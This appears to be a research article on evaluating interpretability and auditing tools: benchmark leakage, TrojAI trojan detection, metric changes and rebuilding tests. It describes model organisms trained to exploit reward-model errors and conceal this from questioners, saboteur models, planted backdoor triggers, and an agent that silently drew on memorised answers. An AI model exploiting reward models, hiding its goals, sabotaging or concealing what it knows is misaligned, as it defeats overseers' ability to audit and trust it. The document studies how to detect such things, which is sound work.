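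The researchers then compared circuits that real methods had found. In ordinary language models, with signals from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 13.2% of pairs for edge subnetwork probing, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG.

These rates overstate the problem. On average, the circuit wrongly ranked higher on faithfulness did only one or two percentage points worse, which is one or two of the 100 new prompts. Different runs of one method often produce almost equally good circuits, so chance alone will cause some misranking. The evidence from the altered circuits is stronger. In ordinary language models, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs differed by at least five points, even with signals from other prompts.

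Geng and colleagues think these misrankings happen because replacing signals gives a circuit's components inputs that they would never get in normal use. The circuit that scores higher may be the one that works best with those inputs. To test this, they took 100 pairs that were still misranked on new prompts and differed by at least half a point. They restored some of the whole network's own signals outside the circuits and measured faithfulness again. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that, once restored, gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

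This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the problem, because the circuits themselves didn't change. The size of their contribution is less clear. The researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, which gave them many chances to succeed, although a set had to work on both old and new prompts. They also acknowledge that the restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't have computed.

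### Higher scores without a truer circuit

The backup heads in GPT-2 small show how a wrong circuit could score well. If a method leaves out the main name movers but includes their backups, the backups take over when the test replaces the name movers' signals, and the circuit completes the sentence correctly. The circuit then has high faithfulness, even though it describes what the network does after damage rather than what it normally does.

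Something similar may have happened on InterpBench, where the correct circuits are known. In nine of the ten networks that Geng and colleagues used, EAP-IG's circuit agreed with the whole network more often than the correct circuit did. In one network, EAP-IG's circuit agreed 100% of the time, while the correct circuit agreed 97.8% of the time. All the circuits for a network were the same size, so EAP-IG must have replaced some of the correct circuit's connections with others.

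EAP-IG may still have got the important parts right, because the researchers had to include every outgoing connection from each component in the correct circuit, and some of these probably do nothing useful. But once a method's circuits behave better than the correct one, a higher behaviour score can't show that they are getting closer to it.

Mueller and colleagues' claim of real progress is therefore strongest for the step from EAP to EAP-IG. EAP-IG ranked the true connections much better on Gupta and colleagues' 16 networks, where overshooting and backups can't raise a method's score. On 13 of Geng and colleagues' 14 tasks, its circuits also agreed with the whole network more often than EAP's did.

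The evidence for progress since then is much weaker, because it comes almost entirely from scores based on behaviour. MIB includes one network with a known circuit, but Arad and colleagues report no scores on it for the methods from the 2025 shared task. The most useful rerun would test those methods, along with Matryoshka Attribution and JuntaLearner, on all 86 InterpBench networks and compare their rankings of the true connections with those of EAP-IG and ACDC.

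## Finding out whether the answer has leaked

The correct circuits for all 86 InterpBench networks are public, so a developer could tune a method on them, and an AI agent could have been trained on them. Most old challenges have the same problem. Answers can leak in five ways: a human auditor hears the answer, an AI auditor learns it in training, a tool's training data contains it, developers tune their method on the test, or a team submits to a leaderboard so often that it fits its method to the hidden answers. Any of these can raise a score even if the method hasn't improved.

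### Auditors who already know the answer

Anyone who has read the paper on Anthropic's 2025 game knows the game's secret, as do the teams who played it. A hint can also give away part of an answer, as it did for the person who solved Casper's image puzzle without studying the network's internals. The only practical check is to ask people beforehand what they have read and heard, which depends on their honesty and memory.

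An AI agent keeps no memory of its earlier runs, which is one reason Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used agents instead of people. But the agent's model may already have learned the answer in training, from the paper that reported it.

When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, it listed the attention heads by layer and number without running any experiments. It correctly identified all three main name movers and all four of the heads that keep the name movers from copying the repeated name. It also wrongly included two heads in the group that detects repeated names.

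The same model powered their research agent, which was supposed to work out from experiments what each head does. The agent never mentioned that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and they didn't perfectly match the published explanations. So an auditor may know the answer even if it doesn't say so and gets an imperfect score.

Haklay and colleagues then tested whether the agent was using its experiments at all. They mixed each real result with a randomly shuffled copy:

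(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

With α at 0 the agent gets the real result, and with α at 1 it gets only the shuffled one. Its score hardly changed at lower values of α but fell sharply above 0.7, so it wasn't just reciting the paper. Its memory may still have helped, because remembering the published answer could make good data easier to interpret, and the agent might still follow bad data that contradicted it.

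A safer choice is a circuit that few people have written about. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 InterpBench networks that implement short programs. It left out the name task because agents might remember it. The short programs are public too, but an agent is less likely to have memorised them. The agents had to describe what each of 163 components does and assign it one of five roles. The best agent got the role right for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role.

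For the NLA study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose an auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that didn't know the original game. Such auditors will become harder to find, because newer models are more likely to have read about an old challenge. Some of the gain from a newer auditor may therefore be due to memory. Giving every tool the same auditor doesn't fully solve this, because any tool will help an auditor less if it already knows the answer.

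An auditor with web access can also look up the answer during the test. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) warns that agents with search tools can find benchmark answers in public copies of the data. Haklay and colleagues avoided this by using Claude without search. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) describes a way to measure how much an agent relies on answers it comes across. The researchers supply the correct answer in some runs and a similar wrong one in others. If only the correct answer raises the score, the agent is probably copying it.

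### Tools and developers that have seen the test

A tool can contain the answer even when the auditor doesn't know it, as the SAE trained on the incriminating documents did in Anthropic's game. Whether this is contamination depends on what the researchers want to show. A company auditing its own model has the training data and can reasonably use it, but success is then weak evidence that the tool would work without that data. Researchers can test this by retraining the tool without the revealing documents and seeing whether its advantage disappears. Some tools also include language models that write prompts or label features, and these models may also have been trained on the paper.

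Developers can contaminate a test without giving their method the answer. Bricken and colleagues used the same game to develop their auditing agent and to test it. They tried to avoid overfitting (fitting a method too closely to particular examples), but they call the reuse "a form of dev/test contamination" and warn that the results may be unrepresentative.

The problem may be worse for their pooled agent than for a single agent, because they introduced pooling to fix a weakness they saw in this game and then measured the improvement on the same game. Pooling may help less on a target where agents fail for other reasons. A good check would be to freeze the agent and run it on a target that wasn't used to develop it.

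### Repeated submissions to TrojAI

Teams in TrojAI could submit a new detector roughly every 12 hours and see how it scored on hidden networks. A team could gradually fit its detector to those networks, without ever seeing them, by keeping the changes that raised its score.

NIST, which ran the tests, didn't give teams copies of the hidden networks. Reese and colleagues explain that people could then have inspected the networks by hand, while the programme's goal was automatic detection. Each team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a single file, called a container. NIST's server copied the container to a virtual machine with no network access, ran the detector on the hidden networks and reported the results to the team.

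NIST also kept a separate holdout set to check for overfitting. The February 2021 round, which used image classifiers, had 1,007 public training networks, 288 hidden test networks and 288 holdout networks. A detector that has memorised the public networks should do better on them than on the other two sets. If a team has fitted its detector to the test set through repeated submissions, the detector should do better on that set than on the holdout set.

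NIST ran the detectors from that round on all three sets and compared their cross-entropy, which is the average of

−ln p

where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer for a network. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69.

One team's submissions show overfitting to the public networks particularly clearly. Its first detector did poorly. The next three did very well on the public networks but badly on both hidden sets, the test set and the holdout set. The fifth did worse on the public networks but better on the hidden ones, and passed the programme's threshold for beating the round. In the examples NIST examined, detectors often did better on the public networks than on the hidden ones, but not significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that the teams had fitted their detectors to the test set through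 repeated submissions.

That is reassuring for a round with 288 test networks, but a small test is much easier to fit, even by accident. Suppose a team submits 60 detectors, about a month's worth, that all score networks at random. If half the networks have trojans, the best detector will typically reach a ROC-AUC of about 0.58 on 288 networks and about 0.89 on 12. TrojAI's April 2024 round of language models was that small and had no holdout set, so BAIT's second perfect score, on a revised version of the round, is especially valuable evidence.

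A detector can also be too specialised without any leak. NIST took detectors from three image rounds and ran them on the networks from all three. One team's round 3 detectors did well on that round but badly on rounds 2 and 4. Some of another team's round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3. A poor score on a different round is weak evidence of a leak because the networks differ in many other ways.

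### Five checks, starting with the easiest

| Check | Sign of a leak | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the auditor about the benchmark, without access to the target | It gives the planted behaviour or the right components | A lucky or well-informed guess |
| Include clean models | It reports the known behaviour in a model that doesn't have it | It expects that kind of flaw in any model |
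| Plant a new behaviour of the same kind | Its success rate drops, or it reports the old behaviour | The new behaviour is harder to find |
| Hold out some targets | The method does much better on the targets used for tuning | Chance, especially with few targets |
| Compare old public items with new secret ones | The new method's lead over the old one is much larger on the public items | The secret items don't suit the new method |

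Asking the auditor takes a few minutes. It is better to ask for the answer itself than whether the auditor recognises the benchmark, and to ask several times, since its replies may vary. The most useful questions are about details that are very hard to guess. Claude may have guessed how a model tracks objects in boxes, but it is very unlikely to have guessed the numbers of seven attention heads. For the reward-model sycophant, a researcher could ask which university supposedly ran the study of reward-model errors. The grader may need checking too, since GPT-5, which marked the explanations in Haklay and colleagues' study, also remembered the name-completion circuit.

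Testing an auditor on clean models shows whether it finds problems that aren't there. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the benign models. Someone guessing at random would get all five right one time in 32. The test was fairly easy because the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they did. In a rerun of Anthropic's game, the clean model could be ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku. An auditor that accused it of exploiting reward models would be relying on something other than evidence from the model.

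Planting a new behaviour is more work but gives clearer evidence. For example, researchers could repeat the training of the reward-model sycophant with different invented errors and a study from a different university. An auditor that still mentioned chocolate or Oxford would almost certainly be remembering the old game. If the auditor only did worse, the reason might be that the new behaviour is harder to find, so researchers should run the older method on both targets for comparison.

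TrojAI shows why a new test has to be as difficult as the original. In the April 2024 round, four teams' detectors got perfect scores on a test in which every planted trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When researchers tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely, and in the worst case it was close to guessing. This could mean that the detectors had fitted the original test, or that less reliable triggers are harder to detect. In a similar experiment with question-answering models, the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

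New targets don't always require new training. TrojAI produced 28,235 leftover networks. Some missed its accuracy criteria, and others were surplus. The surplus ones would make better replacements because they should be as good as the originals.

Researchers can guard against tuning on the test by holding out some targets. This is easy on AuditBench because Sheshadri and colleagues chose 12 models for development. Holding out whole behaviours is safer than holding out individual models, because a tool tuned on one model may have an advantage on others with the same behaviour. If there is only one target, such as the reward-model sycophant, researchers would have to train another to hold out.

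The last check needs both old public items and new secret ones, as in the 2024 image-trojan competition. Its four secret triggers were all everyday objects, so the fairest comparison is with the four public triggers that were also everyday objects. One entry, FEUD, reconstructs a trigger and then uses an image generator to make it easier to recognise. Reese and colleagues report that people shown FEUD's pictures of these public triggers identified the fork 85% of the time, the sandwich 88%, the donut 76% and the apple only 3%, an average of 63%. Casper and colleagues report that FEUD's developers correctly guessed three of the four secret triggers.

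The method's performance didn't collapse on the secret triggers, even though they were probably a little harder to guess, since they fooled the network on 28.5% of images on average, compared with 37.4% for the public ones. But this comparison isn't a precise test for a leak, because different people guessed the two sets and only the public triggers came with a list of options.

A better design would score the old and new methods in the same way on both sets. Suppose the old method scores 40% on the public items and 38% on the secret ones, while the new method scores 70% and 45%. The new method leads by 30 points on the public items but only 7 on the secret ones, so up to 23 points of the apparent progress may be due to a leak. We compare leads instead of raw scores because the secret items may be harder for both methods.

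Researchers do something similar with coding benchmarks. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* cites earlier work in which models identified file paths more accurately for tasks in a well-known public benchmark than for tasks from other repositories. The newer study compares tasks from the same repository, so a difference in difficulty is less likely to explain the result. It also warns that signs of memorisation don't show how the answer leaked.

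### Keeping a test secret

A test is hard to keep secret when a company owns the target model and an outsider owns the test. The outsider usually has to send the questions to the company, or the company has to hand over its model.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to avoid both. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which the model and the test questions were combined only inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents neither side can read, so the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the questions. Cryptographic checks confirm that each side's material stays private.

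OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* gives more detail on a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each side used PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, to submit its material, approve the other's and run the test. An evaluation group called AVERI tested the model with unreleased questions from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Google also could not see the model's responses. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried a similar arrangement in 2024, but only with a public model and public data.

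The pilot tested a model's answers, not interpretability tools. In principle, the same arrangement could let outsiders run a white-box tool on a private target, such as the original reward-model sycophant. That would be harder because an auditor needs to read the tool's output, which could reveal a lot about the model. The two sides would have to agree on what could leave the enclave. The pilot also ran on Google's cloud service, so the evaluators had to put some trust in technology from the company they were testing. An enclave also can't help with answers that have already leaked.

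Keeping the answer key secret also prevents outsiders from checking it for errors. Haklay and colleagues could question the published label of an attention head because both the model and the label were public. With a secret key, outsiders can't try a new tool unless the organisers keep running the test. Sealed testing like TrojAI's suits human auditors poorly, because they need to explore a model and follow up what they find.

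For most challenges, it makes sense to keep only part of the test secret. NIST published one set of TrojAI networks for development and kept others for testing. Organisers can also publish the training recipe, so that other researchers can make similar targets, and release the secret items once replacements are ready. The four secret triggers from the image competition have now been published, so the next rerun will need new ones.

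## Comparing results when the task has changed

New secret triggers would protect the image-trojan test from leaks, but they would also make it a slightly different test. Old tasks rarely stay fixed. Companies withdraw models or never release them, and researchers revise graders they come to consider unfair. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that researchers also justify new methods largely by beating the best score on a benchmark. They therefore need a harder version once the old one leaves no room for improvement. For language models this now happens "with clockwork regularity", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

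### Target, rules and metric

The right way to compare old and new results depends on whether the target, the rules or the metric changed. The target is the network and whatever is hidden in it. The rules set what an auditor or detector gets, such as training data, time and number of guesses. The metric, including any grader, turns the answers into a score.

| What changed | Example | How to compare old and new results |
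|---|---|---|
| Target | A copy of the reward-model sycophant built on a different model | Test some old and some new methods on both targets |
| Rules | Fewer labelled networks for a trojan detector to learn from | Run one method under both sets of rules on the same networks |
| Metric | A different formula or a revised grader | Score the saved outputs again |

A change of metric is the easiest to deal with, provided somebody kept the outputs to rescore. A change of rules requires new runs but no new networks. For example, Reese and colleagues report that some later TrojAI rounds gave teams only one clean and one trojaned network to learn from, to test whether a detector could adapt from a single example of each. To measure the effect of so few examples, someone could run a detector twice on an older round, once with all the labelled networks and once with only one clean and one trojaned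 network.

Results are hardest to compare when the target network has changed, because two networks can behave alike but differ in how easily a tool can interpret them.

### A public copy of a private model

Anthropic never released the original reward-model sycophant. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public copy on Llama 3.3 70B, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Using the same invented documents and the same three stages, they taught the model about the reward-model errors, trained it to exploit them, and then trained it not to confess.

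The copy reproduces the main features of the original. The researchers tested the model on ten errors, with 100 prompts for each. The model had practised exploiting five of them, and the researchers had held back the other five. Training made the model exploit both groups more often. An automated questioner also tried to extract a confession in 100 separate conversations. After the last stage of training, it almost never succeeded, even when the researchers told it the secret.

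But the copy differs from the original in several ways:

| | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Training to exploit the errors | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Direct preference optimisation (DPO) |
| Invented documents | Each began with a special tag | No tag |
| SAE | Trained on data that included the documents | Ready-made for ordinary Llama |
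| Secret revealed when the model writes the user's message | 1.2% of samples | Almost never |
| Secret revealed when the model completes a text about "the assistant" | 11.4% of samples | Almost never |

DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. The researchers chose it because reinforcement learning needs more complicated software. They also tried plain imitation, but the model trained that way didn't extend the behaviour to the held-back errors.

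The last two rows of the table describe black-box techniques that worked on the original and failed on the copy. The first failure could be bad luck, because a technique that works 1.2% of the time would fail in all 100 of the researchers' samples about 30% of the time. Luck can't plausibly explain the second failure. The researchers think their secrecy training carried over to prompts it hadn't covered. That may be right, but the starting model, the training method and the document tag also changed.

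The SAE result points the other way. On the original, an SAE trained without the invented documents had no clear feature for reward-model bias. On the copy, Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature in a ready-made SAE that was active whenever the model exploited an error, for example by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. It was also active on the documents, including mentions of the Oxford study. But in ordinary Llama the feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who didn't know the secret might well have ignored it. The researchers didn't run an auditing game, so there is no success rate to compare.

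Results on the copy therefore can't be compared with results on the original. The introspection adapter revealed 16 quirks on the copy, and the NLA helped auditors win 12% to 15% of games on the original, but these figures don't show which tool is better. Testing an NLA on the copy would be a practical way to find out, since researchers have already tried NLAs on other models built from Llama 3.3 70B.

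### How much the training recipe matters

Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to train the same three quirks into two small language models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a fondness for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines. Six of the methods added the quirk to a finished model using example conversations, invented documents or DPO, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh added the quirk during a DPO stage of the model's ordinary training. The seven methods produced 61 models in total.

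On 435 test prompts, the matched rates of the quirks were roughly 30% for the cake beliefs, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines.

Even so, the differences between training recipes could be very large. In one test, researchers applied the logit lens to the difference between a quirky OLMo model's activations and those of the original model. The lens put 69% of its probability on submarine-related words when they had trained the quirky model on example conversations alone, but only 3% when they had worked the quirk into ordinary training, even though the model trained the second way mentioned submarines slightly more often (80% of the time, against 75%).

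The recipes' order of difficulty also changed with the quirk, the tool and the starting model. Most consistently, working the quirk into ordinary training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering. Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier research had recommended as a way to make quirks harder to find, had no reliable effect. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles, it substantially lowered the score in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four.

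The researchers also trained 96 "student" models on the outputs of quirky "teachers" built from the other starting model. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in students of such models. Replacing a lost target with a student could therefore cut a tool's score by more than half, even if the tool hasn't changed. Students may be harder to interpret because they are trained on their teachers' fairly natural answers rather than on the artificial data that makes the teachers easy to interpret.

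*How to train your model organism* examines the same problem by retraining existing targets. The researchers took 80 models from *Pando*, each with a hidden rule for deciding whether to recommend buying a car. The original training had damaged the models in other ways. A judge could tell their written reasoning on maths problems from the starting model's about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After the researchers used DPO to retrain each model on its original rule, the judge's accuracy fell to about 55%.

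Nine methods were then run on both versions of every model. For each method, an agent had to work out the hidden rule from ten of the model's answers and, for most methods, extra information from a tool. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. On one model whose rule depended mainly on the brand of car, the accuracy of the agent's rule rose from 56% to 76%.

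The study also shows how comparing different targets can mislead. Across the original 80 models, tools seemed to do better on the more capable ones. But so did an agent that saw only the ten answers and never used a tool, and the target's general ability couldn't have helped that agent. The researchers traced the pattern to the rules, because a simple rule is easier to guess and does less damage to a model when trained into it. Once they allowed for the rules' complexity, the pattern disappeared. Comparing the same rule before and after retraining avoids this problem.

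In a further test, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a bias in medical reasoning, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and made 163 versions of the model. All three white-box tools helped an auditor find the racial bias. For an age bias, steering lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. More capable models revealed more about the racial bias, but models with better chat quality revealed less about a gender bias.

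According to both studies, two targets that behave the same aren't necessarily equally easy to read. Neither study's results support adding unrelated chat data by default. Szablewski and colleagues found that adding it didn't reliably make quirks harder to find, and in the later study it made the medical models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons.

The two studies seem to disagree about DPO. Szablewski and colleagues found that students of DPO-trained models were especially hard to read; activation oracles succeeded only 5.6% of the time. When the later study reran the logit lens on 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the DPO-trained ones were easier to read than the others. But this second result holds only when the logit lens is applied to the quirky model alone, without comparing it with the original. In that setting, Szablewski and colleagues' figures for the submarine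 quirk show the same pattern, but the logit lens put less than 0.1% of its probability on relevant words for every recipe. DPO's advantage there is real but probably too small to help an auditor.

### From cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

TrojAI's change of metric is easier to analyse because the detectors' answers can stay the same. The programme first judged detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Reese and colleagues report that early detectors were often right about whether a network had a trojan but gave poor probabilities. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones. The organisers eventually switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the networks.

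Two detectors can swap places when the metric changes. Suppose they give these probabilities of a trojan to four networks:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned network 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Trojaned network 2 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Clean network 1 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Clean network 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| ROC-AUC (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.75 |

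Detector A ranks both trojaned networks above both clean ones, so its ROC-AUC is perfect. But it gives one clean network a 97% chance of having a trojan. The loss on that network is −ln 0.03, or about 3.5, which accounts for nearly all of the detector's average cross-entropy over the four networks. Detector B ranks one clean network above one trojaned network but is never confidently wrong.

Now suppose detector A's developers limit its answers to between 0.1 and 0.9. Its cross-entropy improves from 0.89 to 0.65, but three networks now tie at 0.9, so its ROC-AUC falls from 1.00 to 0.75. An old detector tuned for cross-entropy may therefore look worse than it should under ROC-AUC, even when the score is calculated correctly. A fair comparison needs the probabilities from before the developers limited them.

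The two metrics diverge in the same way for real detectors. The weight-statistics method had a ROC-AUC of 0.95 in both round 15 and round 16, but its cross-entropy was 0.09 in one and 0.23 in the other. In round 18 its ROC-AUC was 0.72, well above chance, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by always answering 50%.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports both metrics and calls cross-entropy strictly more difficult. It is in the sense that a perfect cross-entropy guarantees a perfect ROC-AUC but not the reverse. A detector can still win on cross-entropy and lose on ROC-AUC, as detector B does. ROC-AUC is better for comparing how well detectors separate trojaned from clean networks. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular network also needs to know what score is too high, which ROC-AUC doesn't test. It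 makes sense to publish both metrics, along with the probability for every network. Circuit researchers have a similar reason to keep their raw results, because their scores depend on what replaces the missing signals.

### Linking the old version to the new one

When the target has changed, researchers can link the two versions by running some old methods on the new one and some new methods on the old one. Here is an example with invented success rates:

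| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Old method A | 50% | 30% |
| Old method B | 60% | 40% |
| New method C | 75% | 55% |
| New method D | Not run | 60% |

Methods A, B and C all score 20 points lower on the new version than on the old one, so the new version is harder. Method B, the best old method, fell from 60% to 40%. Method D, the best new method, scored 60% on the new version and would probably score about 80% on the old one. Without the shared results, a reader would see only that the best method scored 60% on each version, and might conclude that nothing had improved.

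Running method C on both versions tests whether the new version is also harder for new methods. Results from the old methods alone would show only that it is harder for old ones. Suppose method C had scored 45% on the old version and 55% on the new one. It would then have scored below both old methods on the old version and above them on the new one. No single conversion between the versions would work, and the estimate of 80% for method D would be worthless. Researchers would have to report results for the two versions separately and say which kind of target each method suits.

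The links also need enough target models. With 50 independent models in each version, method B's fall of 20 points would have a margin of error of about 19 points. Running more methods on the same models helps only partly, because the methods are all tested on the same easy and hard cases.

TrojAI's experiment with less reliable trojans was a link of this kind. For question-answering models, the organisers ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on both versions. Scores fell slightly, and the size of the fall depended little on the original score, so the old results are a reasonable guide to the new ones. For language models, the four detectors that had tied on a perfect score no longer tied on the new version. Their old scores couldn't have predicted these differences, so it is best to link a harder version to the old one before the old one saturates.

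### When scores fall but rankings hold

Image recognition has an unusually thorough example of rebuilding an old test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave the people choosing them nearly the same instructions. Then they tested dozens of existing models on 10,000 new images.

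Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. A straight line predicts the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A model that scored 80% on the old images would score about 69% on the new ones, and one that scored 60% would score about 46%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to about 22. If later models had improved only by fitting the old test images, their lead should have shrunk.

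The researchers think the new images were simply a little harder. To test this, they selected images in three ways, based on how many people had agreed that each image matched its label. Average accuracy ranged from 12 points below the original test to 2 points above it. This 14-point range was about as wide as the spread in accuracy among nearly all the neural networks they tested, so a small change in how someone rebuilds a test can shift scores as much as years of progress.

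In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues that rankings are the main scientific product of a benchmark, because they carry over to new data and scores don't. In one experiment, researchers built a dataset of noisy web images that resembled ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

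Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to modern language model benchmarks that combine many tasks. On some of these benchmarks, adding weak models can change the ranking of the best models. Models may also have trained on material close to the test, so Hardt proposes training them all on the same relevant data before comparing them.

Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of why rankings might hold, although they don't claim it is the true explanation. Suppose each image has a difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If a classifier has skill s, its accuracy is

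Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which rises from 0 to 1. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, classifiers with skills of 2 and 1 score 92% and 76%. On harder images, with μ = 1, they score 76% and 50%. The more skilled classifier wins whatever the values of μ and σ, because the model assumes that all classifiers find the same images hard.

Interpretability methods don't fit that assumption well. Szablewski and colleagues measured their tools on different scales, so their results don't rank the tools directly. But if their models differed only in general difficulty, every tool should have done poorly on the same recipes, and they didn't. TrojAI gives more direct evidence. Linear weight analysis did slightly better than ODSCAN on one round of object detectors and far worse on a later one. Reese and colleagues also report that weight analysis suits networks made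 by further training a public one, while trigger inversion works better on networks trained from scratch. Organisers who switch from one kind of network to the other could reverse the ranking without meaning to.

A likely reason is that interpretability methods rely on different things. One tool may need a trace in the weights, another a difference from the original model, and a third a target model that can describe its own behaviour. A new training recipe can remove one of these and leave the others. Hardt's warning about combined benchmarks also applies. Automated text completion leads the original AuditBench tools partly because half the models learned their behaviour from documents. If only a quarter had, the tool's average would fall from 58% to about 45%.

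Rankings are more likely to hold if researchers make the new targets in the same way as the old ones. Szablewski and colleagues retrained their OLMo cake models with the training data in two new orders, and in most cases the tools' scores barely changed. So a replacement built from the same starting model, with the same data and recipe, may be close enough to the original. But the cake quirk was already hard for most of the tools to find, and scores near zero have little room to change. Repeating the test with the submarine quirk would be more convincing.

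## What a better score on an old test does and does not show

Even a well-designed rerun may support only a narrow conclusion. If the same auditor finds more planted behaviours with a new tool than with an old one, the new tool is better on those target models. People who rely on interpretability usually also want to know whether the tool will work on other models and on flaws nobody planted, and whether its output is true.

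### Four claims a higher score might support

| Claim | Extra evidence it needs | Where NLAs stand |
|---|---|---|
| The method does better on this test | A fair comparison with strong baselines and enough runs | Supported for one target, when the auditor has no training data |
| It does better on tests of this kind | New targets with other planted behaviours and training recipes | Unclear, because the evidence comes from one target |
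| It helps with flaws that arise naturally | Behaviours nobody planted, with causes that experiments can check | No uplift in the main test so far |
| It gives people a true understanding of the model | Correct predictions that people couldn't have made without the explanation | Doubtful, because NLAs often invent details |

A method can satisfy one row of the table and fail the next. For example, BAIT got its perfect score in TrojAI on trojans that all produced fixed sentences, so the score is little evidence of how it would do on other trojans. A tool can also succeed without explaining anything. The fastest human team in Anthropic's auditing game won with an SAE, but an ordinary search of the training documents would have found the same evidence.

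Not everyone needs all four claims to be true. A company that wants to know which models to inspect more closely could use a detector that nobody understands, as long as it works on natural flaws.

### Testing tools on behaviour nobody planted

It is hard to test whether a method that works on planted flaws also works on natural ones, because nobody knows the right answer for natural flaws in advance. The prompt edits described earlier as an example of a measured answer key come from Karvonen and colleagues' project, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). A counterfactual experiment changes one thing and checks whether the outcome changes.

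They took 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and had the target model answer each one 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers and flagged unexpected behaviours. An agent then investigated each behaviour with roughly 10 to 15 experiments. In each experiment, it edited the prompt, collected 30 new answers and counted how often the behaviour occurred. An investigation cost about $1.90.

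Each investigation supplied up to two edits that changed the behaviour and up to two that didn't. The edits that failed were still plausible, since the agent had thought them worth trying. Filtering left 1,294 edits for Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

The test itself is a prediction task. A language model reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit will change the behaviour substantially. It does this with the conversation alone, and again with up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The score is ROC-AUC, which here is the chance that an edit that mattered gets a higher probability than one that didn't. These are the results for Gemma:

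| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and Gemini did significantly worse with the NLA and the SAE. When the researchers varied the number of tool calls and the amount of output per call for Opus, the tools changed its score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The tools also did not help on Qwen3-8B, even when it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

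There is probably a little room for improvement, although the conversation may already contain everything that anyone could use to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples of how edits had affected its own behaviour. On the unfiltered test set, it then scored 0.015 higher than Opus, and a larger model trained in the same way scored 0.033 higher than Opus. They acknowledge that they don't know the highest achievable score, because the effects of some edits may be unpredictable without trying them. The tools didn't improve scores on Gemma's unfiltered set either.

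### Why the tools didn't help

The predictor did use the tools, and they sometimes helped. In one case, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. The proposed edit added a requirement that the chatbot answer in natural language. Nothing in the NLA's descriptions distinguished models that can write text from models that can't, so the predictor lowered its estimate that the edit would matter from 50% to 25%. Lowering it was right, since Gemma kept recommending models of the same kind.

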